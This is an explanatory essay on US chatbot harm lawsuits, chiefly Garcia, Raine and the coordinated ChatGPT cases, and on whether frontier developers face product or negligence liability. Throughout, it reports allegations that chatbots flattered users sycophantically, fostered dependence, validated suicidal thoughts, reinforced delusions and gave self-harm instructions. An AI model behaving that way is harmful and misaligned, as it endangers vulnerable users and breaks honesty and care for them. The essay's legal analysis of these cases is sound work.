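# What chatbot harm lawsuits imply for the liability of frontier AI developers

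## The lawsuits and the legal terms they turn on

Chatbot harm lawsuits are civil cases in which users, bereaved families and US states seek to hold AI chatbot makers liable for suicides, killings, delusions and other harms that followed conversations with a chatbot. The earliest wrongful death case of this kind dates from October 2024. By December 2026 plaintiffs had filed dozens more, most against OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and a smaller number against Google, which makes the chatbot Gemini.

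OpenAI and Google are frontier developers, companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Developers train a general-purpose model for many tasks, and it then runs inside many products. Coding assistants, customer service tools and other companies' apps can run on the same model as ChatGPT. A rule that a court makes for ChatGPT in a suicide case could therefore apply to many other products, and commentators disagree about how far it would reach.

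### Tort, negligence and defective products

A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which a court can make one party compensate another. The plaintiff has to show that the claim is more likely true than not, a much lower standard than in criminal cases. If the injured person has died, the relatives can bring a wrongful death claim for their own loss, and the estate can bring a survival claim for the claims that person could have brought. Plaintiffs mostly want money, but a judge can also order a defendant to act. In April 2026, Judge Harold Kahn in San Francisco ordered OpenAI to keep a man's account suspended after his ex-girlfriend sued, alleging that he had used ChatGPT to harass her (Bloomberg Law, *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, 2026).

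State judges made most American tort law case by case, and state legislatures amend it, so the same question can have different answers in California and Florida. Federal judges also hear many tort suits, typically because the two sides come from different states or countries, but they apply state tort law in those cases.

Most of the chatbot plaintiffs plead two theories. One is negligence, which is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. The plaintiff must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the injury. The evidence is mostly about the company's conduct: what its staff knew, what they tested, and what a careful developer would have done with the same information. Some plaintiffs also plead negligence per se, a variant in which violating a safety statute substitutes for proof of carelessness. Four of eight early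 cases against OpenAI use this variant, according to a tally reproduced by the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy in *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. All four rely on California's criminal ban on aiding or encouraging suicide, and one also relies on the manslaughter statute.

The other theory is strict product liability, under which a maker pays for harm from a defective product even if nobody can show that it was careless. Lawyers sort defects by where the fault lies:

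- A design defect is a fault in the plan of the product, so every unit shares it.
- A manufacturing defect is one unit's departure from the intended design, like a bottle that leaves the factory with a crack.
- Failure to warn means a missing or inadequate warning of a risk that the maker knew or should have known.

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, one of the main cases, the parents of a dead teenager argue that ChatGPT did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect, according to the legal commentary *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). California law also lets a plaintiff ask the jury to weigh a design's risks against its benefits. The outcome then depends largely on whether there was a reasonable alternative design, a feasible safer version that would have reduced the harm at acceptable cost.

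Strict liability applies to products. People who sell a service, such as doctors or accountants, are generally liable only for negligence. OpenAI has argued in court filings that ChatGPT is a service, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). If judges agree, the families will lose their strict liability claims, but they could still try to prove negligence.

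### Motions, discovery and precedent

A lawsuit begins with a complaint, which sets out the plaintiff's untested allegations. The defendant can respond with a motion to dismiss, or its equivalent in California state courts, a demurrer, arguing that the allegations would not support liability even if true. The judge assumes the alleged facts are true and considers only the law. A plaintiff who survives this stage has shown that the legal theory is possible, but must still prove that the chatbot produced the replies in question and that they caused a death.

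The next stage is discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents and testimony. Discovery is important in suits against AI companies because the defendant usually has the complete chat logs, test results and internal messages. After discovery, a judge may still end the case if the evidence leaves nothing for a jury to decide. Otherwise the case goes to trial, unless the parties reach a settlement, which pays the plaintiff but sets no precedent.

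A trial court's ruling makes very little law either. American judges must follow the courts above them, but no other judge has to follow a trial court, even on the same court. Other judges may cite its reasoning if they find it persuasive. Binding rules come from appeals. A published opinion of the California Court of Appeal binds trial courts across that state, and a state's highest court has final authority on its tort law, even for federal judges. The early chatbot rulings therefore carry less weight than their headlines suggest. In November 2025, the plaintiffs' lawyers described chatbot harm as a new kind of mass tort with "a paucity of appellate authority".

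### From *Garcia* to the coordinated ChatGPT cases

Megan Garcia filed *Garcia v. Character Technologies* in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide following months of conversations on Character.AI, an app on which users talk to invented characters. She sued the start-up behind the app, its two founders and Google. On 21 May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of the case, accepting at that stage that the app could count as a product. The judge allowed the wrongful death claim and a claim under Florida's law on deceptive trade practices to proceed, but dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress (Bloomberg Law, *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide*, 2025). The parties settled before a jury heard the evidence, and the ruling is not binding in other cases.

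*Raine* followed in August 2025. The family's law firm, Edelson (2026), describes it as the first wrongful death suit against OpenAI. Adam Raine died on 11 April 2025, aged 16. His parents, Matthew and Maria, allege that GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, fostered a psychological dependence in him, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family.

In its answer that November, OpenAI told the court that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described having suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI is disputing causation, which matters under both theories because a plaintiff has to show that the company's carelessness or the defect in its product caused the injury.

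Earlier the same month, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, the two groups that had brought *Garcia*, filed seven more suits against OpenAI. According to Fortune (2025), they acted for six adults and one teenager, four of whom had died by suicide, and alleged that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. The other three plaintiffs, Hannah Madden, Allan Brooks and Jacob Irwin, are alive and are suing over their own injuries.

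On 14 November 2025 the same lawyers asked California's courts to coordinate these seven cases with *Raine*. Coordination puts related suits from different counties before one judge, who can settle common disputes once. Unlike in a class action, each suit keeps its own plaintiff, evidence and damages. The lawyers argued that the eight cases shared defendants, a version of the product and alleged design faults, including a memory that stored intimate details, humanlike mannerisms and a push to keep conversations going.

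Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request in the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), dated 3 February. By then the list had grown to 12 cases. The proceeding became JCCP 5431, "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases". OpenAI supported coordination, while the Raines and First County Bank, which is suing over a killing in Connecticut, opposed it. Murphy also paused all 12 cases until a coordination judge took over, and barred new discovery motions and further challenges to the complaints in the meantime. The Raines therefore had to wait for the rest of the group, although their suit was the oldest and OpenAI had already answered it. Murphy named the First Appellate District of the Court of Appeal as the reviewing court, so that court could well set a binding California rule on chatbots.

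At a hearing on 24 July 2026, plaintiffs' lawyers said that the group of about two dozen suits could soon grow to 50 or more. Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, expected the litigation to last for years. By 1 December there were 33 coordinated cases, now before Judge Ethan Schulman. In one of the newer cases, Charbel Habib, from Lebanon, alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor to his 15-year-old son Mathias and romanticised death before the boy's suicide in April 2026. Focal News described Habib as the first plaintiff from the Middle East.

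### The *Lyons* ruling and other cases outside the group

Schulman is not hearing every case. On 5 August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Greenwich, Connecticut, after hundreds of hours of conversation with ChatGPT. First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued OpenAI in state court in San Francisco, and that suit is one of the coordinated ChatGPT cases. Emily Lyons, the administrator of Soelberg's estate, sued in federal court in San Francisco on 29 December 2025. Both estates allege that the chatbot confirmed Soelberg's belief that people close to him were spying on him and trying to kill him.

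OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause *Lyons* in favour of the state case. It relied on the *Colorado River* doctrine, from a 1976 Supreme Court decision, which allows a federal court to defer to a substantially similar state case in exceptional circumstances. Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that he found "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve everything in the federal one.

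His reasons bear on how courts may divide up future chatbot cases. The two estates plead the same causes of action, but Seeborg wrote that whether the model encouraged harm to others in a way that caused Adams's death is not necessarily the same question as whether it encouraged self-harm in a way that caused Soelberg's. The answers on the warning claims might also differ, because they depend on what OpenAI knew, or should have known, about each risk. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* quotes him on both points. The ruling settled only where the dispute could go forward, not whether ChatGPT was defective or OpenAI had been careless. Two juries could still hear about the same months of conversation and reach different conclusions.

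Other plaintiffs never used the chatbot. On 10 February 2026, a shooter attacked a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. That April, families of the dead and injured filed seven suits in federal court in San Francisco, alleging that OpenAI failed to alert the authorities after flagging the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" (Michigan Public, 2026). They also allege that ChatGPT was a defective product because it did not challenge the shooter or direct her to help. OpenAI has acknowledged that it did not contact the police. It filed dozens of motions to dismiss in September, according to *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026). No ruling on them had emerged by early December.

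OpenAI lost a dispute over evidence when a California judge ordered the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT made public, as CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reported on 5 December. A lawsuit can therefore make facts public well before a court decides who is liable.

A separate case in federal court in Florida concerns the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI told the court that it could not have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

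In March 2026 Joel Gavalas sued Google over the death of his son Jonathan, aged 36. He alleged that Google's model, Gemini, sent Jonathan on a mission to stage a "catastrophic accident" near Miami International Airport as part of a series of delusions that ended in suicide (O'Brien, 2026). Google replied that Gemini had told Jonathan it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis hotline many times. Bloomberg Law's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* described the case as apparently the first wrongful death suit over Gemini. The case matters here mainly because it involves a second frontier developer with a different model. If the courts treat Google and OpenAI alike, it will be harder to attribute all the litigation to the faults of GPT-4o.

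State governments joined the litigation in 2026, when Florida sued OpenAI in June. On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia also sued, mainly accusing the company of making unfounded claims about safety. These eight states share lawyers, and their complaints contain long identical passages, but each state filed in its own courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) points out that nine state courts will now consider many of the same claims in parallel. None of these courts has to follow another. A state suing over misleading statements to consumers must also prove different things from a parent suing over a death, so a win for Iowa, for example, would not establish that ChatGPT was defective or that it killed anyone.

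### Questions still open in December 2026

As of 5 December 2026, no frontier developer appears to have lost a verdict in a chatbot injury case. In the coordinated ChatGPT cases, there is no public sign of a trial date or of a ruling on a demurrer by OpenAI. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* still described the families as learning whether the law can hold the company responsible.

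The most basic undecided question is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. *Garcia* offers the families some support, but it came from a trial judge in another state and concerned another company's app. Causation is just as unsettled. Judges have often treated suicide as a deliberate act that breaks the causal chain between a defendant's conduct and a death. There are exceptions, but no jury has yet decided whether months of a chatbot's replies fall within one. The shooting cases raise a further problem, because American law does not usually require a company to protect strangers from its customers. California makes an exception for psychotherapists when a patient threatens an identifiable person. Nobody knows whether courts will extend a similar duty to a company that reads warning signs in a chat log.

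The coordinated cases may also leave some questions unanswered, whatever their outcome. They concern ChatGPT, which OpenAI both trains and runs, so Schulman has little occasion to decide who is liable when another company's app runs on the model.

People disagree about what these lawsuits mean for frontier developers. One view is that existing product liability and negligence law already covers general-purpose models, and that courts in these suits are applying it much as they would to any other manufacturer. A second view is that the cases depend so heavily on vulnerable users, one consumer chatbot and early procedural rulings that they settle little about what a frontier developer owes anyone else. A third is that legislatures and regulators should set the safety standard in advance, because juries, which judge one tragedy at a time after the fact, are badly placed to set it.

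## The view that product liability law already covers general-purpose models

Plaintiffs' lawyers and several tort scholars argue that courts need no new doctrine to hold a frontier developer responsible for a dangerous model. The developer builds one system, decides how it should behave and distributes it to millions of people. On this view the system is a product, and its maker should pay for harm from a bad design on the same terms as a carmaker.

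### Why a model might count as a product

Catherine Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, makes one of the fullest academic cases for this position in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). She argues that product liability law developed by absorbing new technologies. In the 19th century, an injured person could usually sue only a seller they had a contract with. New York's highest court ended that limit in *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), when it let a driver sue the manufacturer of his car. Mass production later led courts to create strict liability, partly because outsiders could rarely find out what had gone wrong inside a factory. Sharkey regards AI as the next step in this development. She would allow product claims that concern a risk of grave and widespread harm, and she thinks the scale of harm AI can cause justifies treating it as a product.

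Developers can reply that a chatbot is a service and therefore exempt from product liability. Sharkey points out that courts created this exemption mainly to protect professionals who exercise judgement for their clients. She quotes a California court's definition of a service as "no more than direct human action or human performance". No OpenAI employee composes ChatGPT's replies. All users of a given version share the same parameters, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds, so a fault in them reaches every user at once. However, the same definition describes a product as a physical article, which a model is not.

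Another objection is that AI systems change after release. Sharkey answers that manufacturers already have duties after a sale. A drug company, for example, must revise its label when evidence of a new hazard appears. In *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), the Supreme Court held that a turbine maker could have a duty to warn about asbestos parts that others added later. That was a maritime case about equipment that needed the added parts, which limits its reach, but it supports her conclusion that a developer cannot test a model before release and then ignore what happens to its users. Sharkey (2024) makes the argument at greater length in *A Products Liability Framework for AI*.

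Other scholars have reached similar conclusions. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that tort law needs refinement, not an overhaul, and compares the difficulty of proving what an AI system caused with medical malpractice, where doctors often cannot be sure how a treatment affected a patient. Ayelet Gordon-Tapiero of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem wants courts to treat harmful algorithms in companion chatbots as design defects, according to Steigman (2026), in *Addictive by Design?*

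Sharkey does not think lawsuits alone are enough. She favours a system like the one for medicines, in which a regulator reviews a product before sale and injured people can still sue afterwards. Lawsuits would fill the gap until regulators know enough to write good rules.

Her more recent work also narrows the claim about products. In *Untangling AI Liability* (February 2026), Abraham and Sharkey argued that conventional tort principles, or slight adjustments to them, can resolve many AI cases, including chatbot cases. A court doesn't need to know what happened inside the model to ask whether a design was defective or a company acted reasonably. But they concluded that treating all forms of AI as a product would usually be "unworkable". They would apply negligence to some uses and product liability to others. If courts follow them, a ruling that ChatGPT is a product when it talks to a suicidal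 teenager would not automatically apply when the same model drafts a contract.

### The *Garcia* order

The strongest judicial support for the plaintiffs is Judge Anne Conway's 2025 order in *Garcia*, in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Character Technologies, which makes Character.AI, argued that its app was a service. Megan Garcia replied that it had features of both a service and a product, and that the court should not treat the question as all or nothing.

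Conway began with what counts as a product under Florida law. Florida's Supreme Court has adopted a section of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American tort law, but that section gives only examples of products, such as a car, a water heater and a chair. In new situations, the court looks at the purpose of strict liability and at what other states have done. It has used this approach to extend strict liability to protect injured bystanders and to cover companies that lease out goods.

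Conway then turned to the main obstacle, which is that courts generally refuse to treat ideas, words or images as products. One mother lost her product claim over a video game that she alleged had inspired a player to stab her son. Another court refused to apply strict liability to the words and pictures in Dungeons & Dragons books. Judges in such cases distinguish the physical item, which can be a product, from the ideas it conveys.

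Apps are harder to classify, and courts disagree about them. Conway discussed at length *Brookes v. Lyft*, a 2022 Florida case in which a plaintiff hit by a Lyft driver claimed that Lyft's app had distracted the driver. The judge in that case accepted that the app was a product because the claim concerned a defect in the app, not an idea it expressed. *Brookes* is weak authority because it is a trial court ruling. Conway's other Florida example, a case about the dating app Grindr, is also weak because it was only a recommendation, which no judge had adopted when the parties ended the case.

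Finally, Conway separated Garcia's allegations about content, namely the sexual conversations and the characters' remarks on suicide, from those about design. The design allegations were that the app did not confirm users' ages, lacked ways to report problems, did not let users exclude indecent material and gave its characters human mannerisms. Conway accepted that conversations may ultimately have harmed Sewell Setzer, but wrote that they were "only possible because of the alleged design defects". She therefore held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in it "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

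Garcia's lawyers read the ruling broadly. According to the Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), Conway reached the core issue of whether the language model behind the app was defective. But her holding on product status refers to the app. Age checks and reporting buttons are ordinary software around the model. Only the chatbot's human mannerisms clearly involve the model's own behaviour, and Conway did not explain why she counted them as design.

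Conway's reasoning on free speech adds to the uncertainty. The defendants argued that the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects speech, covered the chatbot's output. Conway wrote that she was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the output was speech, because speech is expressive and the defendants had not explained why words assembled by a language model would qualify. Yet a few pages later she excluded "expressions within the app" from product liability. If a chatbot's words express nothing, it is unclear why a claim about them should fall outside product law. No appeal court will resolve this in *Garcia*, because Conway refused in July 2025 to let the defendants appeal early and the parties announced their settlement on 7 January 2026 (Rinkerman, 2026, *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers*).

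### The social media ruling behind *Garcia*

Conway cited an earlier order that drew the distinction between design and content in far more detail. In that order, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2023) considered claims that Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap had designed their platforms in ways that addicted children. The companies wanted her to classify whole platforms as services, and the plaintiffs wanted them classified as products. She called both approaches "overly simplistic and misguided".

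Gonzalez Rogers rejected the plaintiffs' broadest arguments. She wrote that the platforms are not tangible, because it is the phone that vibrates and makes sounds, and that a company does not turn its platform into a product by employing "product managers". That reasoning weakens the complaint in the Florida State University shooting case, which, as Rinkerman summarises it, relies partly on OpenAI's own description of ChatGPT as a product. She also declined to treat the platforms as products merely because they are software. The plaintiffs had relied on contract cases from the 1980s, and she wrote that a workable analogy might exist but that they had not found it.

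Instead, she examined each alleged fault separately, asking whether the feature resembled something found in physical goods and whether the complaint concerned how the feature worked or what people communicated through it. All nine remaining faults passed this test, including obstacles to deleting an account and filters that alter a user's face. She found the failure to label edited photos a closer question, because a label is tied to the picture's content.

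Only those nine faults had survived her earlier rulings. She had already ruled that Section 230, a federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, barred claims about recommendation algorithms. She also dismissed the product claim over the timing of the companies' own notifications, because fixing that fault would have required them to change when and how much they published, a choice the First Amendment protected.

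The method can produce fine distinctions. According to the law firm Benesch, another federal judge in California rejected a product claim in *Bogard v. TikTok* (2025) because the plaintiffs objected to TikTok's decisions about which reported videos to remove rather than to how the reporting tool worked. But plaintiffs do not need to win on every feature. Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026), in *USA Trends and Developments*, observe that a company that eventually wins on the law may still have to hand over evidence about its design decisions and internal testing well before trial.

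Existing law is also less uniform than this view suggests. The parties before Gonzalez Rogers agreed that Massachusetts, Michigan, North Carolina and Virginia do not recognise strict product liability claims, and that Ohio limits them to tangible things. In California, where most of the ChatGPT suits are pending, the California Superior Court (2023) held a month before her order that social media platforms are not products, but it let the plaintiffs sue for negligence. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found the companies behind Instagram and YouTube negligent in how they designed and ran their platforms (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026, *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law*). Conway also allowed Garcia's negligence claim, reasoning that the defendants had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app and were able to control that risk.

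### Five faults in a general-purpose model

A missing age check is the easiest fault to classify, and both judges treated it as a matter of design. The check happens at sign-up and works the same way whatever the user later discusses. Gonzalez Rogers compared parental controls and age checks to child locks on medicine bottles. A company that runs a chatbot on a general-purpose model can add an age check without retraining the model.

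The lack of a session cut-off also looks like a design issue. Gonzalez Rogers likened limits on time spent in an app to physical timers and alarms, and stressed that they do not depend on what the user sees. A two-hour limit on chatbot sessions fits that description. A cut-off triggered when the user mentions suicide fits less well, because the software has to react to the content of the conversation, but it would probably be more useful in a suicide case.

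Neither judge ruled on memory. A chatbot with memory saves facts about the user and adds them to the model's input in later conversations. Garcia (2025) told US senators that this memory "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids". Storing the facts is a design choice, since a developer can switch the feature off or delete the data after a week. But stored facts do not deepen a user's attachment on their own, so the plaintiff has to show what the chatbot wrote using them. Part of the proof will therefore concern content.

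An agreeable tone is harder still, because no separate piece of software produces it. Developers commonly have people or other models rate sample answers, then adjust the parameters to make highly rated kinds of answer more likely. If the raters favour flattery, the model learns to flatter. A plaintiff can call this a design choice that affects every copy of the model, and can compare it to the human mannerisms in *Garcia*. OpenAI could answer with Gonzalez Rogers's reasoning about notifications, because the only way to make a model less agreeable is to change what it writes, which makes the plaintiff's claim sound like a complaint about speech.

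A specific harmful sentence is the clearest example of content. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court held that the contents of a reference book were not a product, after people who had relied on it to identify wild mushrooms became severely ill. However, some courts have treated inaccurate navigational charts as defective products, because users depend on them and the errors are unambiguous. A wrong drug dose in a chatbot's reply is more like a wrong depth on a chart than a line in a novel. People often ask general-purpose models for facts and instructions, so this exception might apply to them more often than to an app for talking to invented characters. The exception is uncertain, though, because the later Restatement (Third) favors the law of misrepresentation for such charts.

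The line between design and content works reasonably well for social media because users write most of the posts and the company builds the system that presents them. With a language model, the developer's training produces both the general behaviour and the individual words. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the design, but every sentence a model writes is possible only because of how its developer trained it, so every complaint about content could become a complaint about design. The developer can also argue the reverse, that any change to the training changes the words, so every complaint about the training is really about content. Gonzalez Rogers had herself dismissed a suit against Netflix over a series involving suicide on the ground that "[w]ithout the content, there would be no claim", and OpenAI could make the same argument about a transcript.

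Courts could avoid both extremes by asking whether the plaintiff objects to a pattern of behaviour or to a single reply. A developer can measure how often a model endorses users' delusions across thousands of test conversations, and compare that rate with the rate for a model it has trained differently. A jury could assess that comparison much as it would assess the design of a brake. A single reply gives a jury far less to compare. No court appears to have adopted this approach for chatbots yet.

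The judge in the coordinated ChatGPT cases may have to confront the problem more directly than Conway did, because the plaintiffs make allegations about what the chatbot wrote. They allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusional beliefs, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told users how to harm themselves, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

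OpenAI can also cite *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), in which a woman sued over a risk-scoring model that New Jersey courts had used before releasing a man who then killed her son. A federal appeals court held that the model was not a product, partly because information and recommendations are not products. The decision is not binding, and Gonzalez Rogers distinguished it because nobody had sold that model commercially. Frontier developers do sell their models, which weakens the comparison but does not address the court's reasoning that information is not a product.

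### Legislation in Europe and the United States

The European Union has settled part of this question by statute. Under Directive 2024/2853, which replaces product liability rules from 1985, software, including AI systems, is a product whether it runs on a customer's device or in the cloud. A manufacturer is strictly liable if the product lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, and compensation covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. Judges must also consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety.

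European courts will still have to distinguish software from content, because the directive's introductory recitals exclude information as such, including the contents of media files and e-books. A family could argue that a chatbot is defective software, and the developer could respond that the family's complaint is actually about information.

The larger difference from American law is in proof. A claimant who shows that a claim is plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. American plaintiffs already have broad discovery, so this matters most in European countries with narrower disclosure rules. The court must presume that the product was defective if:

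- the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence;
- the product breaches mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm; or
- an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage.

Once a claimant has established a defect, the court presumes causation if the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect. In technically complex cases where proof would be excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. That could help families who cannot explain how training led to a particular reply. The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions. It also generally escapes liability if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states may remove that defence in some circumstances.

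The directive did not yet apply on 5 December 2026. Member states have until 9 December to write it into national law, and it covers products placed on the market or put into service after that date. The deaths in the current American suits would fall outside it even if they had happened in Europe. An older chatbot could still come under the new rules, because a software update that substantially modifies a product counts as a new release.

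Pharmaceutical Executive (2025) suggested that the United States might take a similar approach. The closest federal proposal is the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced on 29 September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over harm from them, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*. Hawley compared an AI system to a defective toy car that injures a child. Individuals, classes of plaintiffs, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General could all sue under the bill, according to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*.

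Under the proposed AI LEAD Act, a plaintiff could sue over careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express promise or an unreasonably dangerous defect. Courts could infer a defect from some kinds of incident and would start by assuming that a danger was not obvious to a user under 18, according to PRIA's bill tracker summary, *AI LEAD Act*. The act would override state law only where the two conflict, as Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* notes, so suits already in state courts would not necessarily end.

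The act would largely remove the argument that a chatbot is a service, at least for claims under the act. It could not override the First Amendment, so developers could still argue that a claim about a chatbot's words punishes protected speech.

The bill is unlikely to pass in this Congress. The Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee the day it was introduced, and WTFVote's *AI LEAD Act* still listed that referral as the latest action in June 2026. Senators Peter Welch and Angus King became cosponsors in March, but PRIA showed no recorded vote by late August. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it without Durbin, who decided not to seek re-election.

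## The view that these cases settle little for frontier developers

OpenAI disputes the product liability argument's premise that ChatGPT is a product. Sceptical lawyers and scholars add that the rulings in the plaintiffs' favour are few and preliminary, and that each death has its own causes. On this view, other frontier developers would learn little about their own liability even if a family won a large verdict.

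### ChatGPT as a service

OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service" in its filings in the coordinated ChatGPT cases, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* notes that courts have typically viewed software as a service, which gives OpenAI some support.

The reasons for the distinction also help OpenAI. Courts have thought negligence law protects buyers of services well enough because, unlike most buyers of mass-produced goods, they usually deal directly with the provider and receive something tailored to their needs. A ChatGPT user has an account with OpenAI, and each reply depends on what that user has typed, so two people using the same version on the same day may have entirely different conversations.

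OpenAI can also rely on the rule that ideas are not products. The leading authority for that rule is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, the case about the mushroom guide. The judges in *Winter* worried that liability without fault would discourage people from sharing ideas. They also rejected the negligence claim, because a publisher has no duty to check the accuracy of the books it publishes.

The negligence part of *Winter* is less useful to OpenAI. Putnam had neither written nor edited the guide, and the readers could in principle have sued its authors. OpenAI trained the model that composes ChatGPT's replies, so there is no separate author to sue. The judges also remarked that software might count as a product if it "fails to yield the result for which it was designed". The remark is not binding, because the case involved no software. It also suits a navigation program better than a chatbot,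 because few people could say what result a chatbot should yield in a conversation about despair.

Developers may raise a related objection to design defect claims. As National Law Review describes it, nobody can trace a given reply to a particular piece of programming, so a court can't identify the faulty part or a safer substitute. Abraham and Sharkey answer much of this objection by pointing out that a court can judge a system's behaviour without explaining its inner workings.

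SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, an essay about social media and California law, replies to the service argument as a whole. It argues that people who point to personalised feeds confuse a product with its output. A hammer is a product whether its owner builds a house or hangs a picture, and a platform's software is the same for everyone who logs on. The point about software also applies to ChatGPT, because one trained model serves every user of a version. But the hammer comparison is weaker for ChatGPT, because a toolmaker does not build the customer's house, while OpenAI's model writes the text that users come for and that many of the plaintiffs complain about.

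### Judge Kuhl's 2023 ruling on social media

The most useful ruling for OpenAI comes from California's coordinated social media cases. In October 2023 Judge Carolyn Kuhl of the Los Angeles Superior Court dismissed all four product liability claims against Meta, Google, Snap and ByteDance, which then owned TikTok.

Kuhl found that the platforms were neither tangible nor similar enough to tangible goods. Users dealt directly with the companies, and the algorithms adapted to each person, so a platform was unlike identical goods that reach strangers through a chain of sellers.

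Kuhl also thought that California's two tests for a design defect, consumer expectations and the balance of risks and benefits, assume a fixed product with a known purpose. Consumers expect a lawnmower to cut grass, but a grandmother may use social media to see photographs of her grandchildren, while a business uses it to find customers. Kuhl saw no reasonable basis for applying either test to something with so many uses.

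Kuhl's last reason was that the plaintiffs accused the companies of deliberately keeping children online while knowing that this would harm them. Product liability depends on the product, whatever its maker intended, so she concluded that negligence, which depends on conduct, suited the allegations better.

The second reason could be the biggest problem for the ChatGPT plaintiffs, because a general-purpose model has even more uses than a social network. SCOCAblog responds that a jury does not need to settle on one use, because no user expects an app to cause mental and emotional harm when used as intended. This is a good answer on consumer expectations, since few people expect ChatGPT to encourage suicide, whatever they use it for. The argument is less convincing on risks and benefits, because a jury might have to weigh one death against the value of the same design to millions of people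 who use it for work or study.

Other judges applying California law have disagreed with Kuhl or with one another, as SCOCAblog recounts. In *Neville v. Snap*, families sued after minors died from fentanyl bought from other Snapchat users. The judge refused to dismiss the product claims and called the choice between product and service a "false dichotomy". Another California court found Facebook more like a service. Two treated Uber's app as part of a transport service, while a federal court called the same app a product.

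*Bolger v. Amazon* gives plaintiffs some help. The California Court of Appeal held that product liability can reach any company in the chain that distributes consumer goods, if the policies behind the law support it, and it gave function more weight than technical definitions. But *Bolger* concerned a laptop battery, which was obviously a product, and the dispute was over whether Amazon should be liable for it. Judge Schulman, who is hearing the coordinated ChatGPT cases, is free to follow either Judge Kuhl or the judge in *Neville*.

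### What plaintiffs keep without the product label

The social media cases show that National Law Review goes too far in predicting that the service argument will be "dispositive" if a court accepts it. According to the summary in the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2024), Kuhl let two claims proceed in 2023: ordinary negligence against all the companies and fraudulent concealment against Meta. She based the negligence claim on California's general rule that people must take ordinary care in managing their property. She reasoned that the rule covered how the companies designed and ran their platforms, and that the plaintiffs did not need to prove a special relationship with them.

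The first of these cases to reach a verdict, *K.G.M.*, went to a jury on negligence without the product claims. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman, alleged that using social media as a teenager had led to addiction, depression, anxiety, body dysmorphia and suicidal thoughts. In March 2026, after more than 40 hours of deliberation, the jury found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent. It awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages after finding that the companies had acted with malice, oppression or fraud, according to *YouTube, Meta challenge jury on social media addiction verdict* (So, 2026). The absence of the product claims did not prevent the jury from awarding compensation or recommending punitive damages.

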